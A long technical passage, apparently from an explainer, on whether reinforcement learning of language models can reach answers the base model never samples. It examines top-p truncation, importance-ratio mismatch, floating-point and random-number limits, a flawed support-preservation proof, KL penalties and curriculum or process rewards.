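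The result also depends on the software recomputing the nucleus from the current policy. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes an early RL method, NLPO, that takes its nucleus from a copy of the policy and updates that copy only periodically, so the boundary stays fixed between updates. If a developer took the copy from the base model and never updated it, RL would be unable to reach text outside the base model's nucleus, just as best-of-n is.

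The nucleus can also shrink. If training raises the first token's probability to 0.9, that token becomes the whole nucleus, and every later rollout uses it at this point. The second token, which the truncated base model drew more than a quarter of the time, can then no longer be sampled, just as the fourth could not be at the start. Only updates made elsewhere can bring it back into the nucleus.

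### Importance ratios

Truncated rollouts also cause problems in the training algorithm. The algorithm has to estimate how well the current policy does, but its rollouts often come from a slightly different distribution. *Off-Policy RL* (2025), an online explainer, says this can happen because the sampling software is a few updates behind or runs different code at a lower precision.

The usual correction is to weight each rollout by its importance ratio:

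ratio = π(y) / μ(y)

where π is the policy in training and μ is the distribution that produced the rollout. A trajectory that π would produce twice as often as μ did counts double. The weighted average over rollouts from μ then equals the average under π, on the condition that μ is positive wherever π is. This is absolute continuity again, with the sampler in the place of the base model. Because ratios can get very large, common algorithms also clip them, often to between 0.8 and 1.2.

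If the sampler uses top-p and the trainer uses the full softmax, the condition fails. In the six-token example, with the weights unchanged, the sampler draws the first token with probability 0.645 and the trainer computes 0.60, so the ratio is 0.93 instead of 1. The ratio is also 0.93 for the second and third tokens. For the fourth it would be 0.04 divided by zero, but the sampler never draws that token, so the trainer never does the division and no error appears. The average therefore omits 7% of the probability. If the fourth token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the policy's true average reward is 0.04, but the estimate is zero however many rollouts the developer collects.

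A ratio of 0.93 is well within the range that clipping permits for a single token, so clipping doesn't reveal the problem. But over 100 such tokens the ratios multiply to 0.0007, even though the two sets of weights are identical.

*Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) works out when the total variation distance, a standard measure of mismatch, can be computed from the sampler's own draws. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. When absolute continuity holds, it equals half the average of |ratio − 1| over those draws. Top-p breaks absolute continuity in the six-token example, where the true distance is 0.07, the share that top-p removed, but the formula gives 0.035. A developer who monitored training with this formula would see only half the mismatch.

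Truncated sampling also distorts the updates. In a full softmax, an update that makes the drawn token more probable raises its logit and slightly lowers every other logit, in proportion to each token's probability. Under plain sampling, a token's own draws also change its logit, so over many draws the updates reflect how well it does compared with the alternatives. An excluded token is never drawn, so its logit falls when a rollout scores above average and rises when one scores below average, regardless of how well the token itself would do.

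Microsoft AI (2026) saw this kind of instability while training its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. When updates still flowed through the logits of tokens outside the nucleus, the mismatch between sampler and policy could become catastrophic, and training diverged within a few steps. One-sided pushes on tens of thousands of excluded tokens seem likely to have contributed.

### Replaying the mask or switching truncation off

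The DeepSeek-V3.2 report (DeepSeek, 2025) describes a fix called Keep Sampling Mask. While generating a rollout, the sampler records which tokens it allowed at each step. The trainer then applies the same mask to the policy before computing any probabilities. Microsoft AI adopted the method, implementing it by setting the logits of excluded tokens to minus infinity. The sampler and trainer now have the same support, so in the six-token example the ratios are again exactly 1 until the weights change.

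DeepSeek and Microsoft AI both had reasons to keep top-p during training, though dropping it would be simpler. Plain sampling sometimes draws an extremely improbable token, and if the rollout scores well, training reinforces that token along with the rest. DeepSeek found that combining top-p with the mask kept the model from mixing languages in its reasoning. Microsoft AI had been using a separate reward for staying in English, and found that top-p was about as effective at preventing stray foreign tokens.

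Recording which tokens the sampler permitted takes storage and adds work in the trainer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a mask of one bit per vocabulary token takes 12.5 kilobytes for each step, or 1.6 gigabytes for a rollout of 128,000 tokens, about the longest that Microsoft AI allowed. A list of only the permitted tokens would usually be much shorter.

A replayed mask also has a definite effect on the excluded tokens. Write π̃ for the masked policy and a for the token that the sampler drew. The gradient of log π̃(a) with respect to the logit of token k is

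- 1 − π̃(a), if k is the drawn token
- −π̃(k), if k is another token in the nucleus
- 0, if k is outside the nucleus

*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves the general form of this for masked policies. Tokens excluded at a step drop out of the calculation, so that step doesn't change their logits. Their logits can still change, but only through updates from other steps and prompts, which use the same weights.

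When RL with a replayed mask reaches this token in a neural network, it does so through the shared weights. A model that is just a table, with separate logits for every context, has no such sharing. If we train it by plain gradient steps with a replayed mask, each update adds as much to some logits in the nucleus as it subtracts from others, so the sum of the first three tokens' logits never changes. With that sum fixed, their combined probability is smallest when all three logits are equal, and even then it is 0.908. This is above p, so the fourth token is left out of the nucleus. Pushing the third token below the fourth doesn't help, because the first two then gain enough probability to fill the nucleus by themselves. The fourth token therefore stays at zero forever in the table, and neither best-of-n nor RL can reach it.

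Li and colleagues' own method removes far less. It uses min-p with a fraction of e^-13, so it removes only tokens less than about two millionths as probable as the top one. This is meant to exclude tokens on which the sampler and the trainer disagree because of rounding. The sampler and trainer compute the mask separately, so a token close to the cutoff can be allowed in the sampler and forbidden in the trainer. Its importance ratio is then zero, and the rollout adds nothing to the update. In low-precision training, Li and colleagues also replace minus infinity with −50, since infinities can produce invalid numbers. The forbidden tokens then have a probability of something like 10^-22 in the trainer instead of exactly zero.

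In their experiments on mathematical reasoning with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model, training without any correction collapsed early, and training with the pruned vocabulary stayed stable. They also bound what the pruning costs. The expected reward changes by at most

maximum reward × number of tokens × largest share excluded at any step

For a thousand tokens, a maximum reward of 1 and an excluded share of one in a million, the bound is 0.001, so a cut this light barely changes the training objective. With the 7% excluded in the six-token example, the bound is 70, which doesn't constrain a reward that can't exceed 1. With top-p at 0.9 there is no guarantee that the change is small, and the developer may be optimising something noticeably different from the full model's average reward.

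Yang and colleagues used the other remedy, turning truncation off by setting top-p to 1 and disabling top-k. The sampler could then draw any token in the vocabulary, and the importance ratios were well defined. They did not run a version with top-p for comparison, so their results don't show which remedy trains better models. With truncation off, every token has a positive probability in the first batch of rollouts, apart from rounding, so RL has no excluded tokens to bring back and Chan's reply applies to the whole training run. The zeros return if someone later compares the trained model with the base model at top-p 0.95, because each model then has its own nucleus, and an answer may be missing from the base model's samples only because the sampler removed it.

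## What floating-point rounding and random-number generators remove

Rounding, the other exception Chan named, remains when truncation is switched off. Yang and colleagues note that softmax sampling keeps every token possible "in exact arithmetic", but computers keep a limited number of digits, and their random-number generators have a limited number of outputs. Both limits give some tokens a probability of exactly zero, mostly tokens so improbable that few developers would ever have seen them.

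### Where a softmax probability rounds to zero

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fraction and a power of two. The exponent bits set how large or small the number can be, and the fraction bits set how close together neighbouring numbers lie. Language models usually run in one of two 16-bit formats, fp16 or bf16, which take half the memory of the 32-bit format, fp32. Bf16 covers the same range as fp32, but its numbers are spaced more widely than those in fp16. The next number after 1 is about 1.008 in bf16 and 1.001 in fp16.

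Each format also has subnormal numbers, which fill the space between its smallest ordinary number and zero at reduced precision. Some systems replace ("flush") them with zero to save time.

| | fp32 | bf16 | fp16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Fraction bits | 23 | 7 | 10 |
| Smallest ordinary number | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 6.1 × 10^-5 |
| Smallest subnormal number | 1.4 × 10^-45 | 9.2 × 10^-41 | 6.0 × 10^-8 |
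| e^-R rounds to zero beyond R = | 104 | 93 | 17 |
| The same, with subnormals flushed | 87 | 87 | 9.7 |

The last two rows give the softmax limits. Software subtracts the highest logit from every logit before taking exponentials, because e^100, for example, would overflow fp32. The top token's exponential is then exactly 1, and the exponential for a token R nats below it is e^-R. fp32 rounds this to zero once it falls below half the smallest subnormal number, at about 104 nats.

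The 30-nat logit range from the earlier probability-floor example is well within the fp32 limit but exceeds the fp16 limit, so a softmax computed in fp16 would round some tokens' probabilities to zero. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, avoids this by computing the softmax in fp32 whatever format the network uses. A low temperature can still make some probabilities round to zero in fp32, because the 300-nat range from the earlier temperature example far exceeds the fp32 limit.

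The probability of a whole trajectory underflows much sooner than that of a single token. If each token has a log-probability of −1 nat, the product of the probabilities rounds to zero after 104 tokens in fp32 and after about 745 in 64-bit fp64. This underflow removes no text, because the sampler draws one token at a time and never needs the product. Training code does need the probability of a whole trajectory, but it adds log-probabilities, and both formats can easily represent a sum such as −1,000.

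Logarithms also rescue single tokens. A function called log-softmax computes the log-probability directly from the logits:

log pₖ = zₖ − M − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − M)

where M is the highest logit. A token 150 nats below the top gets a log-probability of about −150, even though its softmax probability in fp32 is zero. Code that computes the softmax first and takes the logarithm afterwards gets minus infinity instead. A sampler that uses softmax and a trainer that uses log-softmax can therefore disagree about whether the same token is in the support.

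### The random draw runs out sooner

The textbook way to draw a token is to lay the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a width equal to its probability, and pick the one where a uniform random number lands. A typical fp32 generator returns one of 2^24 evenly spaced numbers, about 6 × 10^-8 apart. A token wider than this spacing always covers at least one of these numbers. A narrower token may cover none, and then the sampler can never draw it at that step. If it does cover one, the sampler draws it with probability 6 × 10^-8, however small its true probability. For example, a token with probability 10^-10 has about one chance in 600 of covering a number. Averaged over many contexts, the sampler draws such a token at roughly the right rate, but in any single context the probability of drawing it is either zero or about 600 times too high.

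Rounding can also reduce a token's width on the line to zero. The program places tokens on the line by keeping a running total of their probabilities. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring fp32 numbers are also about 6 × 10^-8 apart, so adding less than half of that leaves the total unchanged. Suppose the total has reached 0.9995 and the remaining 50,000 tokens have probability 10^-8 each. Together they hold 0.05% of the probability, but if the program adds them one at a time, the total never changes and each token gets a width of zero.

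The order of addition therefore matters. For top-p, vLLM's PyTorch code sorts the tokens from least to most probable before adding them, so the small ones accumulate while the total is still small. With p set to 1, that code removes only tokens at which the running total is still exactly zero, which are the ones the softmax had already rounded away. (PyTorch is the software library in which most language models run.)

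Many samplers avoid running totals by using the Gumbel-max method. It adds an independent random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest result. The noise comes from a uniform random number u between 0 and 1:

g = −log(−log u)

In exact arithmetic, the noise has no upper limit, so any token can overcome any deficit, and each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. With 24-bit uniform numbers, the largest u below 1 is 1 − 2^-24, which gives a noise value of 16.6. The lowest possible value is about −2.8 or −4.5, depending on what the generator does with u = 0. Even if a token gets the highest possible noise and the top token gets the lowest, it can make up a deficit of at most 19 to 21 nats, so a token further behind is never chosen.

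JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, uses Gumbel-max to draw from a list of options such as tokens. According to its documentation, the largest fp32 Gumbel value under the default "low" setting is about 16, and sampling can be biased for events with a probability below about 10^-7. The "high" setting raises the largest value to about 32 and lowers the threshold for bias to about 10^-14, but roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling.

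For plain sampling on NVIDIA GPUs, vLLM draws a random number from an exponential distribution for each token, divides the token's probability by that number, and picks the token with the largest result. This is equivalent to Gumbel-max after taking logarithms. According to a comment in the source code, vLLM avoids PyTorch's `torch.multinomial` because it would make the CPU and GPU synchronize. The noise is in fp32 unless the developer turns on a 64-bit option. If the exponential numbers come from 24-bit uniform numbers, the deficit limit is again about 20 nats. With 53-bit uniform numbers, the largest noise value would be about 37.

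The bias sets in a little before the limit. Take a top token with almost all the probability and a rare token R nats below it. The j-th highest noise value is about 16.6 − log j, and the rare token gets each of these values with probability 2^-24. It then wins if the top token's noise is below 16.6 − log j − R, which has probability e^(−aj), where a = 2^-24 × e^R. Summing over j gives a winning probability of 2^-24 / (e^a − 1), where the correct answer is 2^-24 / a. The ratio of the two is a / (e^a − 1):

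| Nats below the top token | Correct probability | Actual frequency, as a share of the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 × 10^-7 | 96% |
| 16 | 1 × 10^-7 | 76% |
| 18 | 2 × 10^-8 | 8% |
| 19 | 6 × 10^-9 | 0.03% |
| 22 | 3 × 10^-10 | 0 |

These deficits are measured after the sampler divides the logits by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, a token with one ninth of the top token's original probability ends up 22 nats below it, so the sampler can never choose it. Even with exact arithmetic, its probability would be only about three in ten billion, too small for anyone to notice its absence.

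### One impossible token and many unlikely ones

The sampler's limit applies to each token separately, so whether it can produce a trajectory at Chan's figure of 30 nats depends on how those nats are distributed across tokens. If a single token accounts for all 30, an fp32 Gumbel sampler never produces the trajectory. If fifteen tokens account for 2 nats each, each token has a probability of 0.135, so the sampler can draw it easily, and the trajectory keeps its correct probability of about 10^-13, apart from the effect of seeds discussed below.

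The sampler removes one of the two 500-token trajectories compared under the calculator argument, the one with a single "duck" token at 40 nats. It can still produce the other, which has 2 nats at every step, although that trajectory is far less probable overall. If long, original proofs resemble the second trajectory, rounding does not prevent the model from sampling them.

Rounding would block a correct answer if every correct trajectory needed the same token at a point where its log-probability was more than about 20 nats below the top token's. But even an exact sampler would need about 500 million draws at that point to produce such a token once, whereas top-p at 0.9 can remove a token that plain sampling would draw once in ten tries. Rounding also removes little probability in total. In a vocabulary of 100,000, tokens with probabilities below 6 × 10^-8 together hold at most 0.6% of the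 probability at any step, and the sampler still draws some of them.

### How many trajectories a seed allows

A random-number generator is a deterministic program that computes its whole sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed. If the seed has 64 bits and everything else about the computation is fixed, each seed produces one trajectory from a given prompt, so there are at most 2^64 possible trajectories, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

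This is a tiny share of the trajectories the softmax allows. A model that is uncertain by an average of one nat per token spreads its 500-token answers over something like e^500, or 10^217, trajectories. Nearly all of them have no seed that produces them, so their probability under the real sampler is exactly zero. Taken literally, this means Chan's reply fails for every system with a fixed seed length, even one with no top-p and perfect softmax arithmetic.

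The limited number of seeds matters little in practice because seeds are unrelated to content. A set of trajectories with total probability P should get about P × 2^64 seeds, so even a set with an improbability of 30 nats should get about 1.7 million. A set is likely to get no seed only if P is below 2^-64, an improbability of about 44 nats, and a developer would have to run all 2^64 seeds to be sure that it got none.

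The exact limit depends on the software. In vLLM's code for Intel GPUs, the generator's state is a 64-bit seed and a 64-bit offset, which records how many random numbers the program has already used. On a server that keeps running, the same prompt can start from different offsets, which raises the limit to at most 2^128. vLLM's code for CPUs picks one of only 2^31 seeds for each new token, so in a given context each token's probability is a multiple of about 5 × 10^-10.

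Shared noise could be a bigger problem than short seeds. On one type of AMD chip, when truncation is off and no request has its own seed, vLLM draws one set of noise and applies it to every text in the batch. Two copies of a prompt with identical logits at the same step then get the same token. The formula for the chance of finding an answer of probability ε in n samples, 1 − (1 − ε)^n, assumes that the samples are independent. Best-of-n run in a single batch with this setup could produce far fewer than n distinct answers.

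RL changes which trajectory each seed produces, so it can reach trajectories that no seed could have drawn from the base model. This is not specific to RL, because any other change to the weights can do the same. So can running the base model with a different batch size, if that alters the rounding enough to switch a token.

### When the sampler and the trainer round differently

In RL, small rounding errors have caused much more trouble than exact zeros. Most systems generate rollouts with an inference engine and compute updates with a separate program, the trainer. Even with the same weights, the two do the arithmetic in different orders and so round differently.

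Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute most of this mismatch to bf16. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding can shift a logit in that range by 0.06 and the token's probability by about 6%. In fp16 the spacing is eight times finer. They generated 32 answers to each of a set of competition mathematics problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and recomputed the probabilities in the trainer. In bf16 the mismatch over a whole answer grew with the answer's length, and in fp16 it was about 24 times smaller.

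So fp16 worked better for RL, even though it rounds small numbers to zero sooner. It has less range but more precision, and the two programs needed that precision to agree.

To test the effect on training, Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 mathematics questions that the model initially answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound RL method should be able to reach nearly 100% on such a set. In bf16, the standard method GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. The only bf16 correction that avoided collapse reached 95%. Simple RL in fp16 reached 99%. On AIME 2024, a separate competition test, the fp16 run scored 39% and the stable bf16 run scored 34%.

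Before the collapses, the mismatch grew until some tokens had a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other, although both used identical weights. The suspected cause is the optimisation itself, but this has not been confirmed.

Changing only the inference engine to fp32 also kept bf16 training stable, but generation became nearly three times slower. Computing only the output layer, or head, in fp32 takes less compute, but according to Qi and colleagues, earlier experiments by other groups showed that this was not enough to prevent collapse. This is probably because the hidden states have already diverged before they reach the head.

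None of this seems to change what a fixed model can solve. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the same model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in bf16, 30.9% in fp16 and 28.4% in fp32. The comparison used top-p sampling at 0.95, so it did not test the effect on very rare tokens.

In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement by loading identical bf16 weights into vLLM and a trainer, then comparing the log-probabilities of the leading tokens at 6,000 points in generated text. They tested a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks.

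| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the disagreement | 0.079 nats | 0.336 nats |
| Share above 0.5 nats | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest disagreement | 1.00 nats | 10.47 nats |

In the largest disagreement, vLLM gave a token about 35,000 times the probability that the trainer gave it. The router helps explain such cases, because a tiny rounding error can make it choose different subnetworks. The two programs chose the same subnetworks in all 24 layers at only 8% of the points. Even at those points, the standard deviation was 0.240 nats, perhaps because different choices earlier in the text still had an effect.

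Yu and colleagues also compared the log-odds (the log of p / (1 − p)) of about 12 million sampled tokens per model. The largest gap was 2.1 nats in the dense model and 19.4 in the mixture-of-experts model, the latter being nearly the whole range over which an fp32 Gumbel sampler can draw a token. In extreme cases, the choice of program could therefore decide whether the sampler can draw a token, and "the base distribution" is ambiguous even with truncation off.

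They found much less benefit from fp16 than Qi and colleagues did. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics, with three runs per method, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests. Their own method stays in bf16 and limits the weight of a token when the trainer gives it much higher odds than the inference engine did.

| Model | No correction | fp16 | Yu and colleagues' correction |
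|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0% | 31.0% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8% | 36.1% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3% | 68.5% | 69.9% |

The gains from fp16 are no larger than the variation between runs. Qi and colleagues had reported higher and more stable training accuracy with fp16 on the base version of the largest of these models. The two results may be compatible, because many of their gains came from preventing collapse, and the uncorrected runs here still ended above the untrained models on average. Fp16 also makes rounding errors smaller but does not ensure that the two programs use the same subnetworks.

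### Whether rounding limits RL

RL draws its rollouts with the same kind of sampler as best-of-n, but training changes the policy's logits and therefore which tokens the sampler can draw, much as it changes the nucleus under top-p. If updates made in other contexts raise a token from 25 nats below the top token to 17, RL can draw it, while best-of-n from the base model with the same software still cannot. The 2022 claim is therefore literally true of this sampler too, although a developer could also make the token possible to sample from the base model by using 64-bit noise.

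In practice, the number of rollouts limits RL long before the random-number generator does. Qi and colleagues used 64 questions per batch and 8 rollouts per question. If an answer had to start with a token of probability 6 × 10^-8, the policy would need about 17 million rollouts on that question to draw the token once, on average. At 8 rollouts each time, the question would have to come up about two million times.

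The tokens that the sampler never draws also cause no numerical error in the trainer, because they never appear in the data. The tokens that do appear normally have finite log-probabilities in both the sampler and the trainer. *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes this, which keeps every importance ratio finite and above zero.

Rounding can also limit RL by erasing updates, a problem best-of-n doesn't have. Fp16 turns very small gradients into zero, so trainers multiply the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by it before changing the weights. Small updates can also be lost when they are added to the weights. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.0001 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of that size changes nothing. Trainers commonly keep an fp32 copy of the weights, in which such updates add up. If the inference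 engine receives a bf16 copy, that weight may need a hundred updates in the same direction before the rollouts reflect any change in it, though with billions of weights, some will cross a rounding boundary at almost every step.

Probabilities can also round up to one. In the dense model that Yu and colleagues measured, this happened in at least one of the programs for 3.7% of the sampled tokens. When the trainer computes a probability of exactly 1, the gradient on the sampled token's logit, 1 − π, is exactly zero. In fp32, the correct gradient would have been at most a few hundred-millionths, so rounding removes very little of the update that RL could have made toward the alternatives.

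## What RL updates do to a sequence that was never sampled

The first version of *The Invisible Leash* (Wu et al., July 2025) states a theorem about zero-probability answers. The theorem rests on the correct observation that RL never scores a sequence outside its rollouts, but it doesn't follow from that observation.

### A proof with a missing premise

The proof is an induction over training steps:

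1. Training starts from the base model, so at first the policy and the base model have the same support.
2. Suppose that at some step the policy gives a correct answer y* probability zero.
3. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, move the weights in the direction that raises the average reward over the policy's own samples, minus any KL penalty.
4. The policy never samples y*, so y* "contributes no gradient component".
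5. Therefore y* still has probability zero after the update, and after every later one.

The paper also concludes, as a corollary, that the limit of the trained model's pass@k as k goes to infinity cannot exceed the base model's. For a model with full support, this is trivially true because both limits are 1.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4. An update changes the weights that the model uses to compute the probability of every sequence, so rewarding one answer can also change the probability of answers the model has never produced. Step 5 would follow if each answer's probability depended on separate parameters that rewards for other answers could not change, but a neural network has no such parameters.

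A tiny model with real zeros shows the theorem failing. Suppose an answer has two tokens, each either a or b, and the reward is the fraction of b's. The model uses sparsemax, the output function that can produce exact zeros. A single weight w serves as the logit of b at both positions, while the logit of a is fixed at 0 for the first position and 1.5 for the second. With two tokens, sparsemax gives b the probability (1 + b's logit − a's logit) / 2, cut off at 0 and 1. Training starts at w = 0:

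| w | Probability of b, first position | Probability of b, second position | Probability of "bb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the start, half the rollouts are "aa" and half are "ba". The b's in the first position are rewarded, so gradient ascent raises w. Once w passes 0.5, b can also appear in the second position, and the reward for it there raises w further. Training raises the probability of "bb" from exactly zero to one, whereas best-of-n sampling from the base model could never return it. A KL penalty would prevent this, because every policy with w above 0.5 has infinite KL divergence from the base model.

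So the 2022 claim can be true of a model whose own output function produces zeros. In a softmax model with finite logits, the situation in step 2 never arises, so the theorem doesn't apply. The current version of *The Invisible Leash* drops the theorem and states that an unmasked softmax gives positive probability to every permitted completion. The paper's experiments, covered in a later section, don't depend on the theorem.

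One part of the argument is still correct. The reward of an unsampled sequence cannot influence training, so any change in that sequence's probability comes from the rewards of other sequences.

### Updates that do preserve zeros

Support preservation holds for any method that only multiplies existing probabilities. Suppose a policy is a table with one entry per complete answer, and each update multiplies every entry by a factor that increases with that answer's reward, then rescales the table to sum to one. An entry of zero stays zero whatever the factor.

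The ideal end point of KL-penalised RL, π*, has the same form, since Korbak and colleagues' formula multiplies each base probability q(y) by exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) over samples from the base model. The formula also limits how far the optimum can raise a positive probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor exp(r(y)/β) is at most e^(1/β). The same factor is never below 1, so its average Z is at least 1. Dividing one by the other gives

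π*(y) / q(y) ≤ e^(1/β)

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states that, for any range of rewards, the absolute value of the log of the ratio is at most that range divided by β.

How tight this cap is depends heavily on β. Take a question whose correct answers together have probability e^-30 under the base model, Chan's figure of 30 nats, and let correct answers earn 1 and all others 0:

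| β | Cap on the increase | Probability of a correct answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 × 10^-13 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2 × 10^-9 |
| 1/30 | 10^13 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10^43 | almost exactly 1 |

The best possible policy still almost never answers correctly with a penalty of 0.1, but almost always does with a penalty of 0.01. The formula therefore gives no general reason to think that RL must stay near what the base model usually produces, although a strong penalty does keep it there.

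With a pass/fail reward, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is never below one. The current version of Wu and colleagues' paper concludes that this ideal update cannot lower the expected pass@k for any k. If a trained model loses correct answers that its base model could give, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as a limited number of rollouts or the sharing of weights. The first version also argued that the update always makes the distribution less varied, but the current one has a counterexample. If the base model gives one correct answer 10% of the time and one wrong answer 90% of the time, multiplying the odds of the correct answer by nine makes the two equally likely. The entropy (the average surprisal) then rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats.

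The cap is relative to the penalty's reference model, and some recipes replace that model during training. ProRL, the main recipe that Wu and colleagues examined, resets it periodically. If each round is fully optimised before the reset, the policy after k rounds is proportional to q(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β), and the cap grows to e^(k/β). A sequence with zero probability stays at zero, but a small positive probability can grow further with each round. The penalty also applies only to prompts in the training set, so nothing in the objective limits how far the policy moves on other prompts.

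Both results describe a policy that can set each answer's probability freely. A real network might be unable to represent the optimum, and its updates do not multiply each answer's probability separately.

### Twenty positions that share one logit

A slightly larger example shows what shared weights do in a softmax model. An answer consists of 20 tokens, each either a or b. All 20 positions share one weight, z, which is the logit of b, and the logit of a is zero. Initially b has probability 0.01 at each position, so the string of 20 b's has probability 0.01^20, or 10^-40 (a surprisal of 92 nats), and no developer will ever sample it.

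Let the reward again be the fraction of b's. The average reward is then simply b's probability p, and its gradient with respect to z is p × (1 − p), which is about 0.01 at the start. Nearly one rollout in five contains at least one b, so the training algorithm can easily estimate this gradient from a batch. With exact gradients and a step size of one, training goes roughly like this:

| Step | Probability of b | Probability of the all-b string |
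|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10^-40 |
| 96 | 0.10 | 10^-20 |
| 110 | 0.50 | 10^-6 |
| 123 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 216 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

With 512 rollouts per step, the all-b string would probably first be sampled around step 114. By then, training has raised its probability by more than 37 orders of magnitude, using only rewards for other strings.

For a small step, one formula describes what happens to any sequence, sampled or not:

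change in log π(y*) ≈ step size × (gradient of log π(y*)) · (update direction)

The dot is a dot product over all the weights. It is positive if the update moves the weights in a direction that makes y* more likely, negative if the direction makes y* less likely, and zero if the update is orthogonal to the gradient of y*'s log-probability. In the example, the gradient of the all-b string's log-probability is 20 × 0.99 = 19.8 and the first update is 0.0099. Their product is about 0.2 nats, so the first step makes the string 22% more probable.

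If the reward is instead 1 for the all-b string and 0 for every other string, the average reward is p^20, and its gradient is 20 × p^20 × (1 − p), or about 2 × 10^-39. Even with exact gradients, training at the same step size would take about 2.5 × 10^37 steps. A real run estimates the gradient from rollouts that all score zero, so the estimate is exactly zero and the policy doesn't change. The model, starting point and target string are the same as in the first case, where RL succeeds only because the reward also ranks the strings that the policy does produce.

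A KL penalty would also change the first case. With the fraction reward, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of each b by e^(1/(20β)). At β = 0.1, this raises the probability of each b from 0.01 to only 0.016, and the probability of the all-b string stays near 2 × 10^-36. At β = 0.01, the probabilities are 0.6 for each b and about 4 × 10^-5 for the string. Raising the probability of each b to 0.99 requires β below about 0.0054.

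The single shared logit speeds up learning in the example but isn't necessary. The model could instead have a separate logit for every possible beginning of the string. The reward for a b in the first position would make b more likely there. The policy would then often continue from a first b, which would let it learn the next step, and so on through the string. Training would take longer, but each step would become common before the next one had to. If the model instead had one logit for each complete string, the all-b string would share no logit with other strings. The gradient for its logit would be its probability times its advantage over the average reward, or about 10^-40. Wu and colleagues' proof treats the policy as a table of this last kind, but language models build every answer out of next-token choices.

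Parameter sharing also raises the probability of sequences that score badly. If the fraction reward is kept but the all-b string scores zero, early training is the same as before, because no batch contains that string. Once the string begins to appear, its zero scores push the probability of b down, and exact gradient ascent settles where that probability is about 0.85. The policy then still produces the all-b string about 4% of the time, because a single logit can't favour b at every position and also avoid that one string. A larger network could learn the exception, but only after sampling it.

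### Partial credit, curricula and transfer

In the successful case, the reward gave partial credit. Other ways of getting a usable training signal work for the same reason.

One is a curriculum, a set of tasks that runs from easy to hard. Suppose each prompt asks for a certain number of b's and the reward is all-or-nothing. At the start, the model learns nothing from a prompt that asks for 20 b's. It succeeds once in a hundred attempts when asked for one b, and the gradient is the same p × (1 − p) as before. If the prompts share the logit, learning transfers fully between them. Training on the short task alone raises the probability of b to 0.99, and the model then solves the 20-token task on 82% of attempts without ever having been rewarded on it. In a real network, two prompts share all the weights but use them differently, so the dot product above might be large, negligible or negative.

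Another is a process reward, which scores an answer while the model is still writing it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate how much this can help. In their setting, each prompt has only one correct answer, which is N tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of k tokens, and training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. An outcome reward checks only the finished answer, whereas a process reward checks after each token whether the answer is correct so far. With a process reward, the learner can therefore try tokens at one position until it finds the right one, then move to the next.

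If the base model is no better than random guessing, the number of reward checks needed for a sequence of N tokens and a vocabulary of size k grows like k^N with outcome rewards and like N × k with process rewards, leaving aside terms for accuracy and for how clearly the features separate right from wrong. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, k^N is 10^100 and N × k is two million. In a synthetic test, correct answers that started near probability zero stayed there under outcome rewards but became more likely under process rewards. However, the analysis assumes an extremely informative process reward, which requires a person or program that can recognise the one correct beginning at every token.

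A plain pass/fail check can also give partial credit if imperfect answers sometimes pass. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a model that already has a set of basic skills and has to learn which one to apply at each of S steps. Only the final result earns a reward. They define the task-advantage ratio of a skill at a given step as

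ρ = P(pass | the model picks the skill here) / P(pass | it picks another skill here)

and prove that the average update raises the logit of that skill if ρ is above one and lowers it if ρ is below one. The size of the update also depends on how often the model picks the skill, and it vanishes if the model never does. If the right skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α at every step, training finds the right sequence of skills in a number of iterations that grows with S² and with 1 + 1/α.

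We can apply this to the 20 tokens, with b as the right choice at each position. Suppose each wrong choice, a, multiplies the answer's chance of passing by 0.9, so an answer with three a's passes with probability 0.9³. The starting policy then passes about 12% of the time, although it practically never gets all 20 choices right. The ratio for b is 1/0.9, or 1.11, at every position. Rollouts that pass contain slightly more b's on average than rollouts that fail, and RL can use that difference to make b more likely.

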